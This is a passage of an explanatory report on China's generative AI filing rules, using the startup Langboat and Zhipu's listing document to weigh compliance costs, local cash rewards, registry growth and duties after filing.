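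By 2026 Langboat presented itself mainly as a supplier of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Its products included LangClaw, which lets companies build and manage "digital workers", as well as an agent builder, a knowledge base and a meeting assistant. Langboat says all of these are based on its own Mengzi models, and the 2023 code was still at the foot of the page. This is weak evidence that the filing covers LangClaw, because Langboat prints the same line across its site. The question may not matter for many customers, because Article 2 exempts a company's use of LangClaw if it is only for its own staff, whichever version of Mengzi it runs on.

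## What compliance cost and gained a startup

Langboat has published no account of what the filing cost, how many people worked on it or what business it lost while it waited. The nearest substitutes are a few anonymous accounts from other companies and the listing document of Zhipu AI, a Beijing startup whose GLM model was in the first group that officials accepted.

### The work before a public launch

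Writing test questions may be the biggest job. The safety requirements call for at least 2,000 general questions and 500 that the model should refuse. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) repeats much higher numbers that people familiar with the matter gave the Wall Street Journal: 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of the questions to decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These numbers are at least ten times the published minimums and well above what NetEase recommends, so they may describe the largest developers or the strictest provinces. Langboat has not disclosed how many questions it wrote.

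Companies also have to clean and check their training data. A Financial Times report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes companies weeding out problematic material and building a database of sensitive keywords. Human reviewers must check 4,000 items however large the collection is, but the software check covers 10% of the data, which would be more than a trillion of the tens of trillions of tokens that Langboat reports. Langboat also trained on text from online communities, which is presumably harder to clean than books.

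The draft of the Interim Measures would have made compliance harder by holding all training data to the government's information controls. That would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The final text dropped the demand, but the safety requirements later restored part of it by limiting illegal or "unhealthy" content.

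The cost of staff and legal work is harder to estimate. A company has to write the self-assessment report, the user agreement and the annotation rules, and its managers have to sign for the results. Some companies pay outsiders to help. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a cottage industry of online vendors who promise to guide clients through the filing, alongside more formal safety firms. Langboat has not said whether it hired outside help.

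A company has to pay for both filters and retraining, even though they overlap, because officials also test the model with its filters off. A person at one company told the Financial Times that it failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Poor feedback adds to the cost, because engineers may retrain a model to fix something officials hadn't objected to.

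The last cost is the revenue a company loses while it waits. A startup whose only product is a consumer chatbot could lose all of its income in China. Langboat was better placed because it could keep selling private installations for customers' internal use. In 2023, Zhipu earned 112.6 million yuan, or 90.4% of its revenue, from installations on customers' own infrastructure and the rest from cloud services, according to its draft listing document on the site of HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. If Langboat's sales were split similarly, a few months' delay to its public service cost it little immediate income. Langboat doesn't publish its revenue, though, and some of Zhipu's installations may have served the public.

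### What Zhipu told investors

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The summary of its listing document lists China's "evolving and extensive" AI regulation as a major risk because further requirements could harm the business. According to The Star, Zhipu warned in the full filing of the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations. It said it could not assure investors that regulators would always find it compliant. Companies disclose many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is better evidence that the burden exists than that it is large.

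The accounts in the summary have no line for compliance. They do give some sense of proportion.

| Zhipu, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 |
| General and administrative | 32.3 | 66.3 | 133.6 |
| Loss for the year | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 |

Legal and regulatory staff would normally fall under general and administrative expenses. In 2023, the year of Zhipu's filing, the company's general and administrative expenses were about an eighth of its research spending, and they also covered all other head office costs. The cost of technical compliance is harder to isolate. Zhipu buys data cleaning and model evaluation from outside suppliers and outsources some data annotation, but it would need much of this to build a good model under any rules.

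The document also states that Zhipu's products had required "no regulatory approval", although GLM had gone through the filing process more than two years earlier. The most likely explanation is that a filing is legally only a record, so a company can truthfully tell investors that it needed no approval.

Zhipu is only partly comparable to Langboat. It had raised more than 8.36 billion yuan before its listing and had 657 people in research and development by June 2025. Langboat had raised several hundred million yuan by March 2023. The recommended minimum for the keyword list is 10,000 entries for both companies, regardless of model size. Langboat, which promotes small, cheap models, therefore probably spends a larger share of its budget on compliance than Zhipu does.

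### What a filing was worth

The most direct gain was permission to serve the public. Langboat opened the second version of Mengzi GPT to general users in January 2024, the month after the filing.

Customers also need the filing number, because a business that offers a public app built on Mengzi has to display it. For investors, filing removes a possible objection. In *AI企业出海（二）* (2026), a guide for startups expanding abroad, Han Kun lawyers 刘, 段 and colleagues list algorithm and model filing among the requirements that have made legal checks more important in AI funding deals. They warn that any systematic gap in compliance can hold up a deal. By their figures, investors put 105 billion yuan into unlisted Chinese AI companies in 2024, so a clean compliance record was worth having. It is unknown whether the filing helped Langboat raise money, as its March 2023 funding round came nine months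 earlier.

Dozens of cities in five provinces also pay a one-off cash reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, Qian reports. Xuhui district in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models, and several local governments offer vouchers for computing time.

These sums are useful to a small company. Five million yuan is about a twentieth of Langboat's third funding round and more than the roughly $535,000 that the startup MiniMax reported paying to rent computing to train its M1 model. For Zhipu, the same reward would have covered less than 1% of its 2023 research spending. Beijing is one of Qian's five provinces, but she gives no figure for Haidian district, where Langboat has its office, and Langboat has not announced a reward.

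The rewards make the registry less reliable as a measure of progress. Qian suspects that the money influences where some companies file, or whether they file at all. The five provinces account for more than 80% of the models in her data, and the places with the highest rewards have the most filings. Those places are also rich and already had most of the talent, so the pattern can't show how many filings the money produced.

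### Large firms and small ones

Fixed costs favour large firms. A company with one product has to pay for the keyword list, the test questions and the staff who maintain them out of that product's sales, while Alibaba or ByteDance can reuse them across many services. Repeated testing adds to the advantage, because a large firm has income from its other businesses during another round of corrections. It also learns from each filing what officials object to, which helps it prepare the next one when the official test is secret.

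Large firms also have some influence on the rules. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes at the draft stage. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the 2025 safety standard. But small firms benefited from the changes too. The exemption for models that don't serve the public probably helped a startup with only enterprise customers more than it helped Baidu.

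Many startups, however, have completed the filing process. Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan were in the first group to do so, in August 2023, ahead of Alibaba's main model. Private companies have filed most of the models in Qian's data every year since 2023. The growing number of filers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the registry also includes state telecom companies, universities and large groups with several entries each, such as Inspur, a state-linked IT group with seven models.

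Startups can also get official help, though most of it came too late for Mengzi. In July 2024, a registration centre for algorithms, backed by local government bodies and Huawei, opened in Beijing's Mentougou district. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* (2024) describes it as the first of its kind in China. The centre advises companies on law, policy and the documents for model filing, and registers intellectual property in algorithms and data. It sits beside a large computing centre that runs on Huawei chips. Registration there appears to record who owns an algorithm, so it would not replace a CAC filing.

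The first six companies to register were Baichuan, iFlytek, ModelBest, Vision Intelligence, Object Eye and SuperMap. The list includes both startups and established firms such as iFlytek, so the centre served larger companies as well as small ones.

Regulators have also tried to speed up filing. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and cut companies' compliance costs. By February 2026, Beijing had introduced one-on-one guidance and reported an average filing time of two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is the low end of the two-to-five-month range in Qian's national data.

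The filing procedure is probably harder on small companies, but there is little sign that it determines which of them survive. Zhipu's research spending quadrupled in the year after its filing, an increase far larger than any plausible bill for keywords and test questions. The main gap in the evidence is that there is no record of failed applications. In May 2024, the technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed a filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to launch anything, and it is not known how many of the rest belonged to startups that gave up.

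Small companies may also have avoided the problem by changing what they sell. Bit Wise suggests that the stricter requirements for public products could lead companies to sell to businesses instead, or to launch abroad while they wait for a result at home. Langboat sold to businesses from the start, so the filing rules can't explain its choice of market, though they gave it another reason to stay in it.

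### Duties after the filing

A provider's work continues after it files. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC stays in touch with a provider after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. The formal duties have also grown. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by 解, 任 and 周, also of Han Kun, traces them from the algorithm rules of 2022 to new measures on humanlike services in 2026.

The simplest duty is to display the model's name and number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) still requires this of apps that are already online. The code at the foot of Langboat's web pages appears to serve that purpose.

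Since September 2025, providers have also had to label generated content with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. This rule applies to Mengzi's public chat service and probably to marketing copy that customers generate through the API. A bank that uses a private copy only for internal reports is exempt for the same reason it is exempt from filing. Langboat's customers have to do some of the labeling work themselves, since a visible label can disappear when somebody pastes the text into another document.

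The national safety standard, in force since November 2025, would matter to Langboat whenever it makes a major change to its public model, such as a move to a new generation of Mengzi. Keywords and test questions also need regular updates, so some of the compliance work continues for as long as the service runs. The final standard has more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The translators' note to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and update their models.

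The rules on humanlike services are aimed at companion chatbots such as MiniMax's Xingye. The December 2025 draft barred providers from designing products to replace social interaction. It also required them to train chatbots only on government-approved information, and to build emotional profiles of users so that they could intervene if someone showed signs of self-harm. Langboat's meeting assistant and knowledge base have little in common with such products. A "digital worker" with a name and a friendly manner is closer, but it would probably fall under the rules only if it offered the public something like companionship. The rules are more likely to affect Langboat through a customer that builds a companion app on Mengzi and then asks what the model was trained on.

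Filing has also spread to new kinds of product. The CAC's filings for September and October 2026 included three services that run on the phone and one humanlike service. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports seven phone-based services for July and August. A small Mengzi model would suit a phone, and these cases suggest that running a public service on the user's device does not exempt it from filing.

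### From 64 filings to 1,245

The table gives running totals. The figures for February and April 2026 come from adding each period's new entries to the total for the end of 2025.

| Date | Filed services | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 62 to 64 | 0 |
| April 2024 | 117 | – |
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
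| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The totals for the end of 2025 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The new entries for January and February 2026 are from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and those for March and April are from a second Digital Policy Alert notice. The figure of more than 6,000 in some English-language reports is not comparable because it includes algorithm filings.

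Local registrations are catching up with new filings. There were 44 registrations for every 100 filings in 2024 and 74 in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations were slightly ahead, at 520 to 497. That lead depends entirely on September and October, when 224 apps registered, so it may not last. The number of registered apps in Beijing also rose, from 147 in January 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), to 352 by 19 November, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

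The growth has made the credential less distinctive. Mengzi GPT was one of about 64 models that could lawfully serve the Chinese public at the end of 2023, and one of 1,245 by October 2026. In early 2024, a customer might have picked Langboat partly because few suppliers had a filing number, but that reason no longer applies.

### The choice in 2023 and the choice now

In the autumn of 2023, Langboat could file Mengzi GPT or keep to private installations. Building a public app on another company's filed model was hardly an option. The first models had been filed only weeks earlier, and the CAC's totals include no local registrations from before 2024. Langboat had already paid to train Mengzi, so filing would add only the cost of compliance.

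A startup today can avoid most of both costs by calling a filed model through an API and registering its app with the local CAC office. Since the Guangzhou guide limits this route to direct calls, a startup that fine-tunes an open model for a public service will probably need the full filing.

Registration saves little time, since it usually takes two to three months and Beijing now reports an average of two months for a full filing. Registration mainly saves money, because the startup doesn't have to train a model or get it through the official tests. But the startup then depends on its supplier's prices, and its product refuses the requests that the supplier's model refuses.

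01.AI, the other language-model company that Kai-Fu Lee backed, has moved in this direction even though it has its own filed model. Qian reports that it has concentrated on business services since early 2025 and mainly uses DeepSeek to build its customers' workflows.

A startup still has reasons to file its own model, and local rewards are one. Another is that some companies would rather buy AI from an independent supplier than from a technology giant that competes with them, as Zhipu argues in its HKEX document. Zhipu has an interest in saying so, but the argument fits Langboat's customers in banking and translation. With a filed model, Langboat can also supply startups that choose registration, though it has to compete for them with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download for free.
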